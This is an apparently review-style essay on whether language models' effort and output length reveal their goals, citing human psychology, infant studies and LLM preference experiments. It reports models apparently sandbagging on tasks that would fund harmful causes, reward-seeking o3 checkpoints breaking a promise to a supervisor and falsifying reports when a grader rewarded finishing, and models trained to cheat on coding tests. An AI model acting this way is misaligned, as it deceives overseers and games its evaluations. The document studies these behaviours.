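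The second experiment also recorded brain activity. A signal soon after the cue was stronger for high reward and for high efficacy, but showed no sign of combining them. A later signal, just before the Stroop word appeared, reflected the combination, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Pupil size, a common measure of effort, didn't change with reward and was smaller when efficacy was high, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

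Responses took roughly 650 milliseconds in the second experiment, so ten times the money made people less than 1% faster.

Incentives can also change whether people prioritize speed or accuracy. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* (Leng, Yee and colleagues, 2021), 32 people did as many Stroop trials as they wanted in intervals of 8 to 12 seconds. Each correct answer earned 1 or 10 cents, and each error cost 1 or 10 cents. Larger rewards made people faster without affecting their accuracy. Larger penalties made them slower and more accurate, so they completed fewer correct trials.

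Leng and colleagues explain this with a person who tries to maximize

(R × (1 − e) − P × e) / T − E × v²

R is the value of a correct answer, P is the penalty for an error, e is the error rate and T is the time per answer. v is how quickly the person gathers evidence, which improves with attention, and E sets how heavily the effort of paying attention weighs against the reward. The person can also choose how much evidence to require before answering. In this model, a larger reward mainly favours paying more attention, while a larger penalty mainly favours waiting for more evidence. Participants' speed and accuracy fitted both predictions.

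A single measure of performance therefore can't show how much someone wants to succeed. A person who answers quickly may care a lot about the reward or very little about the penalty. The length of a model's response is ambiguous in the same way, since extra text might reflect a more ambitious answer or more checking for mistakes.

### Effort that people value

People also do crosswords and play chess without being paid, which is hard to explain if effort is purely a cost. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, review several cases in which effort adds value. People value products they have assembled themselves more than the same products ready-made, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. The prospect of discomfort can increase donations to charity.

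In their own experiment, people chose between money and an item that came with different amounts of stair-climbing. Some participants had experience of the real climb and could see the item, while others only imagined both. In the real condition, more climbing made the item less valuable to people when the climb was still ahead, but more valuable when it was behind them. Marcowski and colleagues model the value of an item worth x, obtained with effort E, as

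value = x × [1 + ω × δ₁ × E^γ₁ − (1 − ω) × δ₂ × E^γ₂]

The first term in E is the value effort adds, and the second is the value it takes away. ω (omega) is the weight on the first term, from 0 to 1. The deltas set the size of each effect, and the gammas set how it changes as effort increases. For example, someone with ω at 0.5, δ₁ at 0.4, δ₂ at 0.2, γ₁ at 0.5 and γ₂ at 1 would enjoy a little work but dislike a lot of it, valuing a $10 mug at $11 after one unit of effort, $10 after four and $7 after nine.

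Some people valued the item more as effort increased, some valued it less, and others changed direction along the way. However, a formula with five adjustable numbers can fit many patterns, and climbing stairs is physical effort, not mental effort. The experiment still shows why choosing the harder option doesn't prove that effort has no downside, since the person may also be getting something in return.

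### Choosing a task and working at it

Language models also seem to prefer some kinds of work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 10 words or 20, and then do the one they chose. Three jobs were tedious, including converting temperatures and sorting words, and three were creative, including writing metaphors and crossword clues. At the same output length, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones. The gap was larger in more capable models. Among reasoning models, it grew partly because the more capable ones chose the longer version of creative jobs more often.

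Models also choose content they like less often when it costs more. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 chose its favourite content 55% of the time on average, but only 28% when that content cost ten times as many coins as the least-liked option. Claude Opus 4 went from 42% to 36%. One could object that the models were just comparing numbers of coins.

Neither experiment tests effort the way Frömer and colleagues did. An employee can prefer one assignment to another and still work equally hard on both. To test whether effort follows what a model wants, a researcher has to keep the task the same, change what success leads to, and say nothing about how hard to try.

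### Models that rate their own motivation

Nahum and colleagues first asked five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) to rate how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, on a scale up to 100. The ratings were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two ratings of the same task. Programming tasks tended to score high, and repetitive ones, such as counting from 1 to a billion, scored low.

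The ratings also predicted what the models did. They correlated weakly with response length (0.18 to 0.30) and more strongly with overall quality as graded by GPT-4o (0.33 to 0.41). When a model had to pick one of two tasks and consistently picked the same one, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average.

These are the averages over all five models for some of the motivating and discouraging sentences that the researchers put in front of the tasks:

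| Sentence before the task | Reported motivation | Tokens written | Quality (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.2 | 541 | 5.41 |
| Promise of $1,000 | 82.4 | 523 | 5.22 |
| Threat of losing money | 91.3 | 569 | 5.18 |
| Threat of punishment | 87.4 | 411 | 4.87 |
| Trying is futile | 68.1 | 465 | 5.16 |
| The task is meaningless | 55.5 | 381 | 5.00 |

Calling the task futile shortened responses by 14%, and calling it meaningless shortened them by 30%. Both descriptions lowered response quality in every model. Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if motivation links their reports, choices and effort.

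The effect of threatening punishment is hard to reconcile with this. The threat raised reported motivation by 12 points, but responses became 24% shorter and were worse than responses to either discouraging sentence. GPT-4o also reported more motivation after reading that trying was futile (85.8, up from 81.6), while its answers got shorter and worse. Similarly, models picked the task with the $1,000 reward 81% of the time, but the promise of $1,000 made their answers slightly shorter and worse on average.

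Some of these numbers are rough. The researchers cut responses off at 1,000 tokens, which can hide an increase in length and make a long answer look incomplete. This probably affected Gemini most, since its responses averaged 761 tokens without any added sentence. GPT-4o graded every response, including its own.

### Preferences between good causes

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect their behavior, without instructing the models to act on those preferences. They asked five leading models, which they don't name, to compare every pair of 72 possible donation recipients and say which had the more positive impact on the world. Rankings based on these answers correlated closely with the models' direct rankings (0.91 to 0.92).

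In separate conversations, a user who had just won $1,000 asked which of two recipients to give it to. The advice closely followed the earlier rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give advice when the recipients ranked low. But asking for this advice is nearly the same as asking about positive impact. A model could answer both consistently because it has a stable opinion about which recipient does more good, whether or not it wants that recipient to get the money.

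To test performance, the user asked for help with a true-or-false reading question and promised to donate the prize to a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient higher, and two showed no relationship. The fifth tended to be less accurate for recipients it ranked higher, but this did not meet the researchers' significance threshold on the larger of two question sets. The differences were small. In one of the two models that were more accurate for preferred recipients, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427.

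This reading test left little room for effort, because the models had to answer in one word and the researchers had set reasoning as low as possible. Agent tasks, in which models can search the web and run programs, leave more room for effort. Slama and colleagues tried 53 general assistant tasks and 16 cybersecurity challenges with each model's five most preferred and five least preferred recipients. They found no significant difference by preference in any model, but they warn that the experiment was too small to detect small effects, even with 2,650 runs per model on the assistant tasks and 800 on the cybersecurity challenges.

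Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training models to be helpful may lead them to do their best for any user, whatever the cause. Or the models' preferences may be associations learned from text, strong enough to produce a stable ranking but too shallow to guide their work.

### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a more direct test, using tasks where a model's effort could visibly affect the result. They tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The tasks were essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on what went wrong in an incident, and translations from Chinese to English.

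Zhou and Ackerman first measured each model's preferences. The model chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different numbers of people or animals, or enacting different policies. A statistical model turned these choices into a score for each outcome, and the scores correctly predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. The preferences were also orderly in that saving more members of the same group almost always scored higher.

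Each model then wrote two entries for a supposed writing competition, both for the same task. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. For DeepSeek V3.2, saving 60 humans was near the top among the animal outcomes, and saving one jellyfish was at the bottom. Three other language models compared the entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

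Zhou and Ackerman report win rates, meaning how often the judges preferred one side when they didn't declare a tie. A rate of 50% means that the difference between the prompts had no effect. They repeated the comparison with three other changes to the prompt:

| Entry counted as winning | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
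| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The instruction to try hard clearly improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the "world-class" role did so in 10, and offering a preferred outcome did so in none. Offering a preferred outcome added less than one word to an essay on average, while the instruction to try hard added 17.

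The judges called a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes. Leaving out ties can only exaggerate a difference. If each tie counted as half a win, the win rate would be about 50.6%. Even the top of the interval for preferred outcomes is only 3.6 points above chance, compared with 26.8 points for the instruction.

Harmful outcomes did affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, without using the models' rankings. After they excluded refusals, entries were worse on average when winning would fund one of these causes. The effect was clearest for grant abstracts, where the harmful side won only 29.9% of the time, and it also appeared in translations. For essays and incident reports, the intervals included 50%. Zhou and Ackerman say the effect looks like sandbagging, which means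 deliberately performing below one's ability.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The three studies measured different things, so their results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Nahum and colleagues found their correlations by comparing different tasks. In response to their paper, Ackerman has suggested that a high rating could reflect a model's confidence that it will do a task well, in which case the rating would predict performance without causing it. Their data support this, because the models' confidence in completing a task correlated at 0.78 with their overall motivation. The collection also included 169 tasks involving physical actions, which a chatbot can't do, and 70 that it should refuse. A model is likely to rate such a task low and then give a short answer that scores badly, which would contribute to the correlation even if motivation had no effect on performance.

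The comparison with human judgments supports the same conclusion. In all, 162 people judged how motivating 60 of the tasks would be for a typical person and for an AI. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with the judgments about a person (0.47) than with those about an AI (0.39). The models rated volunteering at an animal shelter as highly motivating, which is a sensible answer for a person and one that a model could have learned from human writing.

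The added sentences don't change the task, so a forecast can't explain their effect. But they may work as instructions, and Zhou and Ackerman's instruction to try hard shows how much an instruction alone can change the writing. A model called "world-class" could also simply write as a world-class writer would.

Preferred outcomes avoid this problem because they contain no instructions about how to write. Slama and colleagues also kept the task fixed and varied the recipient according to each model's own preferences. But only Zhou and Ackerman did this on tasks where they had shown that a different prompt could raise quality. In their experiment, a model's stated preferences had no detectable effect on the quality of its work. The small accuracy differences on the reading questions don't contradict this, since they appeared in only some models and one model tended in the opposite direction.

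### Objections to the null result

The models may not have believed the scenario. A sponsor who will save 1,000 lives if an essay wins a competition is not very plausible, and a model that recognizes a test has no reason to work harder for the prize. Ackerman replies that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. When the models reasoned before writing, they rarely expressed suspicion and more often treated the offer as real.

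The evidence from the reasoning is helpful, but the argument from harmful outcomes is weaker. Safety training could make a model write less, or more cautiously, whenever a prompt mentions something like a bioweapon, even if the model thinks the competition is made up. The harmful results therefore show that the models registered the sponsor's promise, but not that they expected it to come true.

Another objection is that the models may already have been writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman answer it convincingly. Entries written under an instruction to try hard had easily beaten entries from the ordinary competition prompt, so the models had room to improve. Yet entries written for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time against entries from the ordinary prompt. Letting the models reason before writing didn't help either.

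The answer doesn't extend to every task. Ackerman reports that a strong appeal for effort had no effect on tests of science, competition mathematics and programming, apparently because models perform as well as they can on these by default. Zhou and Ackerman also found that preferred outcomes didn't improve performance on such tests, but this is weak evidence about whether effort follows what a model wants if even a direct order to try harder makes no difference.

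The experiment also has no human baseline. People, too, might write equally good essays for causes they rank high and low. Ackerman agrees that a baseline would be useful, but says that it was beyond the project's scope and budget and that the main point stands without it.

In the first two experiments by Frömer and colleagues, people sped up by only about 5 to 10 milliseconds when offered ten times the money. Probably no judge would notice a similarly small improvement in an essay. A null result in models therefore shows a difference from people only if people in the same competition would do better work for the causes they prefer.

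There is also a hint that models may hold back for outcomes they dislike without trying harder for ones they like. When Zhou and Ackerman sorted the pairs by how far apart the two outcomes were in the model's ranking, the tenth with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57.3%. The win rate didn't rise steadily up to that point, and across all pairs a larger gap didn't reliably predict a win. Ackerman attributes the high figure to the policy outcomes, where models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low, much as they did for harmful causes.

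### Separating wanting from reacting to words

The harmful outcomes are the best candidate for a case where a model's effort follows what it wants, so it would be worth finding out why the writing got worse. A researcher could keep the harmful cause in the prompt and change only what triggers the funding. The comparison in each case is with the same competition and no stated outcome:

| When the sponsor funds the harmful cause | If the model wants to prevent it | If the model reacts to the harmful words |
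| --- | --- | --- |
| If the entry wins | Worse writing | Worse writing |
| If the entry loses | Better writing | Worse writing |
| If a coin lands heads | No change | Worse writing |

Only the first row resembles what Zhou and Ackerman tested, and the two explanations predict the same result there. Their predictions differ in the second row, provided the model has room to improve and understands the rule. Asking the model a few questions about the rule after the task would check whether it understood.

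The coin flip is adapted from Frömer and colleagues' efficacy condition. It would also improve on the sentence about futility, which combined a warning that the model would probably fail with a message that it shouldn't try hard. If a model prefers one outcome and its effort follows what it wants, it should write better when quality decides the winner than when a coin does. The prompt should describe both rules in equally neutral language, and the researcher should both count reasoning tokens and judge the writing, because a model could think for longer without producing a better essay.

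To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52%, such a study would need about 4,900 comparisons without a tie, assuming the comparisons are independent. At the rate of ties that Zhou and Ackerman found, that means more than 10,000 pairs of entries.

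## Inferring goals from effort allocation

We often judge how much someone wants something by how much effort they make to get it. If a colleague drives four hours to a concert, we assume they like the band, but we learn much less when someone who lives next door to the venue attends. If using tokens were a burden to a model in the way that effort is to a person, we could infer the model's goals from where it uses them.

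### How observers infer value from effort

Adults and older children infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they put into reaching it, according to the McGovern Institute's *How badly do you want something?* (2017). *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether 80 babies make the same inference.

In the first of three experiments, infants watched an animated character try to reach a square or a triangle when a barrier fell in its way. It jumped a low barrier to reach the square but turned back at a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the triangle but turned back at a tall one. It reached both shapes equally often, and every jump took the same time. The character then stood on level ground between the two shapes and went to one of them. Infants looked longer when it chose the square,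 and psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. The other two experiments used ramps and gaps instead of barriers and found the same result. Across all three, infants looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when the character chose the shape it had put less effort into reaching, and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other.

Liu and colleagues explain this with a simple formula for the utility of taking action A to reach goal S:

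U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

R is the reward of reaching the goal and C is the cost of the action. The medium barrier is the most informative. The character jumped it for the triangle, so the triangle was worth more than the jump. It refused the same jump for the square, so the square was worth less. Real agents are less consistent, so the full version of the theory uses probabilities:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) × P(R, C)

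The observer starts with beliefs about likely rewards and costs, P(R, C), and gives more weight to combinations that would have made the observed action likely.

Inferring goals from effort works only if agents avoid wasting effort, and infants seem to expect that. In *Better Together*, they looked longer when an agent took a hard route to a goal that it could have reached easily (10.3 seconds, compared with 8.1). Accepting danger can also reveal how much someone values a goal. *Dangerous Ground* gives the example of a parent who runs along a cliff edge after a child because the child's safety matters so much. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants also count mental effort as a cost.

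Even visible effort can be ambiguous. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* considers two explanations for the preference in its title. The toddlers may have noticed that one climber faced a harder hill, or concluded that anyone attempting it must really want to reach the top.

Economists rely on a similar inference when they use "real-effort tasks", such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table, to measure how hard people will work for pay. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Effort* that these tasks assume a human worker, who gives up time and attention to do them. They gave eight such tasks to 23 models. Every model got every addition problem right, while average accuracy on Sudoku was 25%. The most expensive model cost less than $0.40 for 20 attempts at a task, whereas a person might earn $0.25 for each correct answer.

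Promising language models $0.50 per correct answer made no difference to their accuracy, which averaged 68.6% with the promise and 68.1% when the prompt said there was no pay. Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computation. That conclusion goes too far, since a reasoning model can write more or less before it answers. The models had little room to do so in this experiment, because the researchers had set adjustable models to high effort and capped output at 2,048 tokens.

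### Why length alone doesn't reveal a goal

The infants could see how high each barrier was. We can count a model's tokens, but we can't see how much effort each one took, if any.

In the earlier formula for the best length, doubling both V, the value of success, and k, the price per token, leaves the running example at 2,303 tokens. This is harmless in itself, like quoting every amount in cents instead of dollars. The trouble is that a longer response could come from a higher value, a lower price or something else entirely:

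| What changes | Length | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2,303 | 90% |
| Value and price both double | 2,303 | 90% |
| Value doubles | 2,996 | 95% |
| Price halves | 2,996 | 95% |
| An instruction adds 30% to the length | about 2,996 | 95% |
| The problem is harder (s = 1,680) | about 2,996 | 83% |
| The problem is much harder (s = 6,140) | about 2,996 | 39% |

Accuracy helps identify the harder problems, but it can't show whether a model writes more because it values a correct answer more, because its training penalized tokens less, or because it was asked to be thorough. Suppose a model writes 2,303 tokens on legal questions and 2,996 on equally difficult medical ones. It may value a correct medical answer twice as much, or its training may have penalized tokens half as much on medical questions.

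The formula also assumes that the model chooses the length of its output to maximize something. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on such assumptions. They divide an agent into a reward function, which specifies its goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A model that writes at length on medical questions might have the goal of answering them correctly, a habit of writing at length regardless of its goals, or even the goal of answering incorrectly and a planner that systematically fails to achieve it.

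Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, and the reversed one is about as simple. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily help either. An observer needs an assumption about how the agent turns goals into actions, such as the infants' assumption that agents don't waste effort. With a language model, a researcher can look for support for that assumption in how the model was trained, or in experiments that change one thing at a time.

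### Penalties that differ by domain

A model's reasoning can differ in length between subjects simply because training penalized length differently for each. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that adjust the target length to a task's difficulty or importance. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) used a separate length penalty for general tasks to encourage more reasoning on them. A model trained this way might reason at length about everyday questions because its developers wanted it to.

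Training can favour a subject without the trainer intending it. The training for *Apriel-Reasoner* covered five domains and penalised tokens less on hard problems, so a domain with more hard problems would have a lower average penalty per token. A shared token limit can have a similar effect. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gave a model 5,120 tokens for three problems, with no penalty for tokens within that limit. What the model gave up by using a token on one problem then depended on the other two. If medical questions happened to appear mostly alongside easy ones, a model could learn to write more on the medical questions.

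In these cases, the lengths reflect the trainer's priorities or accidents of the training data. A researcher could test whether penalties caused a difference in length between two subjects by training two copies of a model with the penalties for those subjects swapped. If the difference reverses, the penalties caused it. A weaker check, for a finished model, is to ask the same question with different stakes. If the model has a habit of writing longer answers about medicine, its answer to a medical question should be equally long whether a patient's treatment or a pub quiz depends on it.

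### Motivation copied from human writing

A model could also copy patterns of motivation from human writing, such as working harder for a good cause, without sharing the motive. The length of its outputs would then reflect the writers' goals. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Claude Opus 4 sometimes paused to reflect instead of working on its task, and described this as good for its own learning and character. A person might give the same reason but, unlike the model, would keep what they had learned.

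Imitation might also explain why models avoid tedious work. Wang and colleagues argue that a wish to save tokens can't be the reason, because it would affect creative tasks just as much. They add that developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks. But they couldn't test the models before that later training to see whether the aversion was already there.

Another way to detect imitation is to change what the model believes about people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told ChatGPT and Qwen that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value but that people treated them differently. In a second study, the added information didn't show which currency people liked. For example, the models were told that people prefer 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits, as anyone would when the two are worth the same. Other runs reversed the currencies.

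A researcher could adapt this by telling a model in some runs that people work harder for one charity, and in other runs that they work harder for another. If the model's effort changes with the statement, the model isn't acting on a fixed preference. It might be copying people, or it might be treating their behaviour as evidence about which charity is better. The uninformative version helps to separate these explanations, because it gives a model that responds only to evidence no reason to change its effort.

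### Trained aversion to harmful outcomes

In Zhou and Ackerman's study, competition entries got worse when winning would fund a harmful cause. Safety training may explain this. If so, the goal came from the developer, though it could also have become the model's own.

A short answer on a sensitive subject isn't enough to show an aversion to harm, because models avoid other things too. Wang and colleagues let models choose which of two questions to answer, and estimated that, other features being equal, they would choose the safer question over one with a high risk of harm about two times in three. The models would avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome more often, about six times in seven, and obscene questions more often still.

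A researcher could test whether a model is responding to harm or to alarming words by using tasks that contain only one of them. A history essay on chemical weapons contains alarming words but harms nobody, while a warm letter to a lonely stranger can do harm if the user has explained that it is part of a fraud. If the model is responding to harm, it should hold back on the letter but not on the essay. It should also hold back less on the letter if the user explains that it is for training bank staff to recognize fraud. Reversing what triggers the harmful outcome, as in the previous section's test, would provide further evidence.

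### Pursuing the grader's approval

A model might also learn to aim at whatever earns a good score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its output. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

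Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what models believed. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. They didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognize that it was being tested.

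The conflict between the two authorities matters because in early trials, when the researchers changed beliefs about only one authority at a time, models assumed that the others would agree with it. For example, a model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style may adopt it because it thinks users like it too.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task:

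| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before the researchers changed its beliefs as after it learned that the grader rewards finishing, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. On 14 coding evaluations, the late version also followed the grader's preferences on neutral matters of style more than the early version did, while behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

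The method mostly worked on models with known aims. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the correct aim, though the user-pleasing version often still leaned towards the grader. It also gave higher readings for two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short.

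Højmark and colleagues measured choices, but their method would also work for length. One copy of a model would learn that the grader rewards long reasoning while users want short reasoning, and the other would learn the reverse. If the number of tokens follows the grader's preference, the model is using tokens to get approval. If the model only has a habit left over from a length penalty, both copies should write about the same amount. The trainer decides what earns a good score, sometimes by mistake, but the aim of scoring well is a reward-seeking model's own, and its developers probably didn't intend it.

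### A test in four steps

A reader who suspects that a model's effort reveals a goal can check in this order:

1. Fix the difficulty, the instruction and the price. Use the same model, problem, effort setting and token limit throughout, and say nothing about how hard to try. Confirm that more tokens improve the model's answers, and that a direct request for more effort makes them longer.
2. Vary only the outcome. For example, a correct answer sends $1,000 to a hospital and nothing to a museum, or the other way round. Naming both in every prompt keeps the wording almost identical. Count the tokens and grade the answers separately.
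3. Repeat the comparison in a different kind of task.
4. Use the result to predict a separate choice, such as which of the two should receive a donation when there is no problem to solve.

*Social Priors* (2026) has a useful design for the second step: it presents the same tasks in versions that differ only in whether the work benefits a user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. But telling a model that no one will read its work may also suggest that it needn't try, so it is cleaner to compare two versions that each have a real beneficiary.

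With the price and difficulty fixed, the running example makes the relative value of two outcomes measurable:

V₁ / V₂ = exp((t₁ − t₂) / s)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the average lengths for the two outcomes. If s is 1,000 and the model writes 693 more tokens for the hospital, it values that outcome twice as much as the other. In the third step, on a different task where s is 500, the difference should be about 347 tokens, because the hospital should still be worth twice as much. A model with a fixed habit of adding 693 tokens whenever a hospital might benefit would fail this check.

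There is some evidence that preferences carry over between tasks. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which their own payoff could conflict with other people's and with the environment. They estimated what the models valued together with flaws in how they decided, such as planning only one step ahead. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks predicted play less reliably, so the separate choice in the fourth step shouldn't be the only evidence.

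That choice is still useful because both options take the same few tokens, so token count can't explain which one the model picks. A model that passes all four steps has a consistent preference that affects its work. The preference could have come from human writing or from safety training, and the tests described earlier would help tell which.

### What a null result means

If the request for more effort worked but the outcomes made no difference, the number of tokens the model uses on those tasks doesn't reveal which outcome it prefers. The strength of that conclusion depends on the number of runs. Suppose s is 1,000 and response lengths for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens. With 100 runs per outcome, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 400 tokens, so it could easily miss a model that values one outcome 40% more than the other. Detecting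 a 100-token difference, which corresponds to about 10% more value, would take nearly 1,600 runs per outcome.

A null result doesn't show that the model has no goals. The model may not have believed the money was real, or it may care equally about hospitals and museums. It may also have a preference that affects which actions it chooses but not how long it thinks. Zhou and Ackerman also acknowledge that more valuable outcomes might have had an effect.

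A reward-seeking model would also produce a null result, even if it had a strong goal. It would have no reason to work harder for either recipient, because a correct answer earns the same score whoever gets the money. A researcher who gets a null result should therefore also change the model's beliefs about the grader. If that has no effect either, the answer remains uncertain, because Højmark and colleagues warn that the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs in a way that affects its behaviour.

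## Changing a model's goal and measuring what competence remains

A developer who knows what goal a model is pursuing may want to change that goal. If the model then scores lower, it may have lost some of its problem-solving ability, or it may only be stopping too soon. Stopping too soon is much easier to fix, so it helps to know which one happened.

### A search with a replaceable goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A neural network might learn to do this, and its learned objective could differ from the one its trainers used. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In new mazes with blue doors and other red objects,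 it might head for the red objects and navigate as well as it did in training.

Behaviour alone doesn't show that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. Similarly, a language model could write more on hard problems without using any internal objective.

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes using the separation between search and goal. With good enough tools for reading a model's internals, a developer would find the model's search process and its own concept of the desired goal, such as "what the user intends", then point the search at that concept. This works only if the model has such a concept and a search process that accepts different goals.

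Commenters on Wentworth's post doubted the second assumption. One cited the chess engine Stockfish. Its search could serve any objective, but much of its speed comes from rules of thumb about which positions lead to a win. If its goal were to have as many pawns as possible, those rules and its stored endgame solutions would be useless. Another pointed out that if a system considers ten plans and picks the best, most of the work may be coming up with the ten. Changing how it picks won't help much if all ten serve the old goal.

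Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide wherever the destination is. A clean change of goal needs shortcuts like that, or enough extra search to make up for the ones that no longer apply. In a reasoning model, extra search could mean extra tokens, so a retargeted model might be able to do its new job but need more tokens than it used for the old one.

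### Why people are a poor fit

A commenter expected that someone who could read and edit a person's brain still couldn't give that person a new goal. Wentworth thought this was basically possible, though the result would be quite different from a human, and listed things one person had done at work, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. People clearly can work towards goals that others give them, but their old goals still affect what they notice and know.

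Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) showed the effect on attention in *Value-driven attentional capture*. People first searched for coloured circles, and one colour usually earned them more money than another. Later they searched for the one shape that differed from the others, with no rewards, and colour was irrelevant. They were slower when one of the other shapes had the colour that used to earn more money. Some of their attention still went to the old goal even though they had accepted the new one.

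Interest has a similar effect on learning. *States of Curiosity Modulate Hippocampus-Dependent Learning via the Dopaminergic Circuit* (Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath, 2014) found that people remembered the answers to trivia questions better when they had been curious about them. They also better remembered unrelated faces shown while they waited for those answers. Someone who takes up a new goal therefore brings knowledge shaped partly by their earlier interests.

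Training also selects what a model knows, so this is a difference of degree. A larger, practical difference is that a developer can keep a copy of the model with its old goal and give it the same problems as the model with the new goal.

### New instructions

The simplest way to change a model's goal is to give it a different instruction, which leaves its weights unchanged. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent instructed to reach a goal square in a grid. The agent coped with changes to the grid that kept the difficulty the same, but harder grids and irrelevant objects that resembled goals affected its behaviour. When such an agent keeps failing, it may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it but unable to reach it.

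An effort setting is an instruction too, but it's meant to change how many tokens the model uses, not its goal. Anthropic tells users that lowering the effort of its Claude models keeps their core capabilities intact and removes time spent on planning, exploring options and checking, but it offers this as product guidance rather than a measured result.

### Further training

Further training can change a model's aims more permanently, and several studies have found that it can do so with little loss of general ability. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), training models to behave unsafely had no significant overall effect on their scores on four common tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no change in scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after training on examples of a malicious character, but lower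 scores after training on incorrect advice.

We would expect this result from retargeting if the malicious character amounts to a goal and not just a manner of speaking. But a multiple-choice test of knowledge needs little reasoning, so it could miss a change in how long the model reasons. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sensibly flags a result as potentially confounded when misalignment rises and capability falls by more than 5 percentage points.

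*Safety Tax* (2025) found that training reasoning models to be safer lowered their average reasoning accuracy by 7.09% with one dataset, SafeChain, and by 30.91% with another, DirectRefusal. Both datasets taught safety, so safety itself is not a convincing explanation for the difference. If DirectRefusal consists of quick refusals, as its name suggests, it may have taught the models to stop thinking early on mathematics as well.

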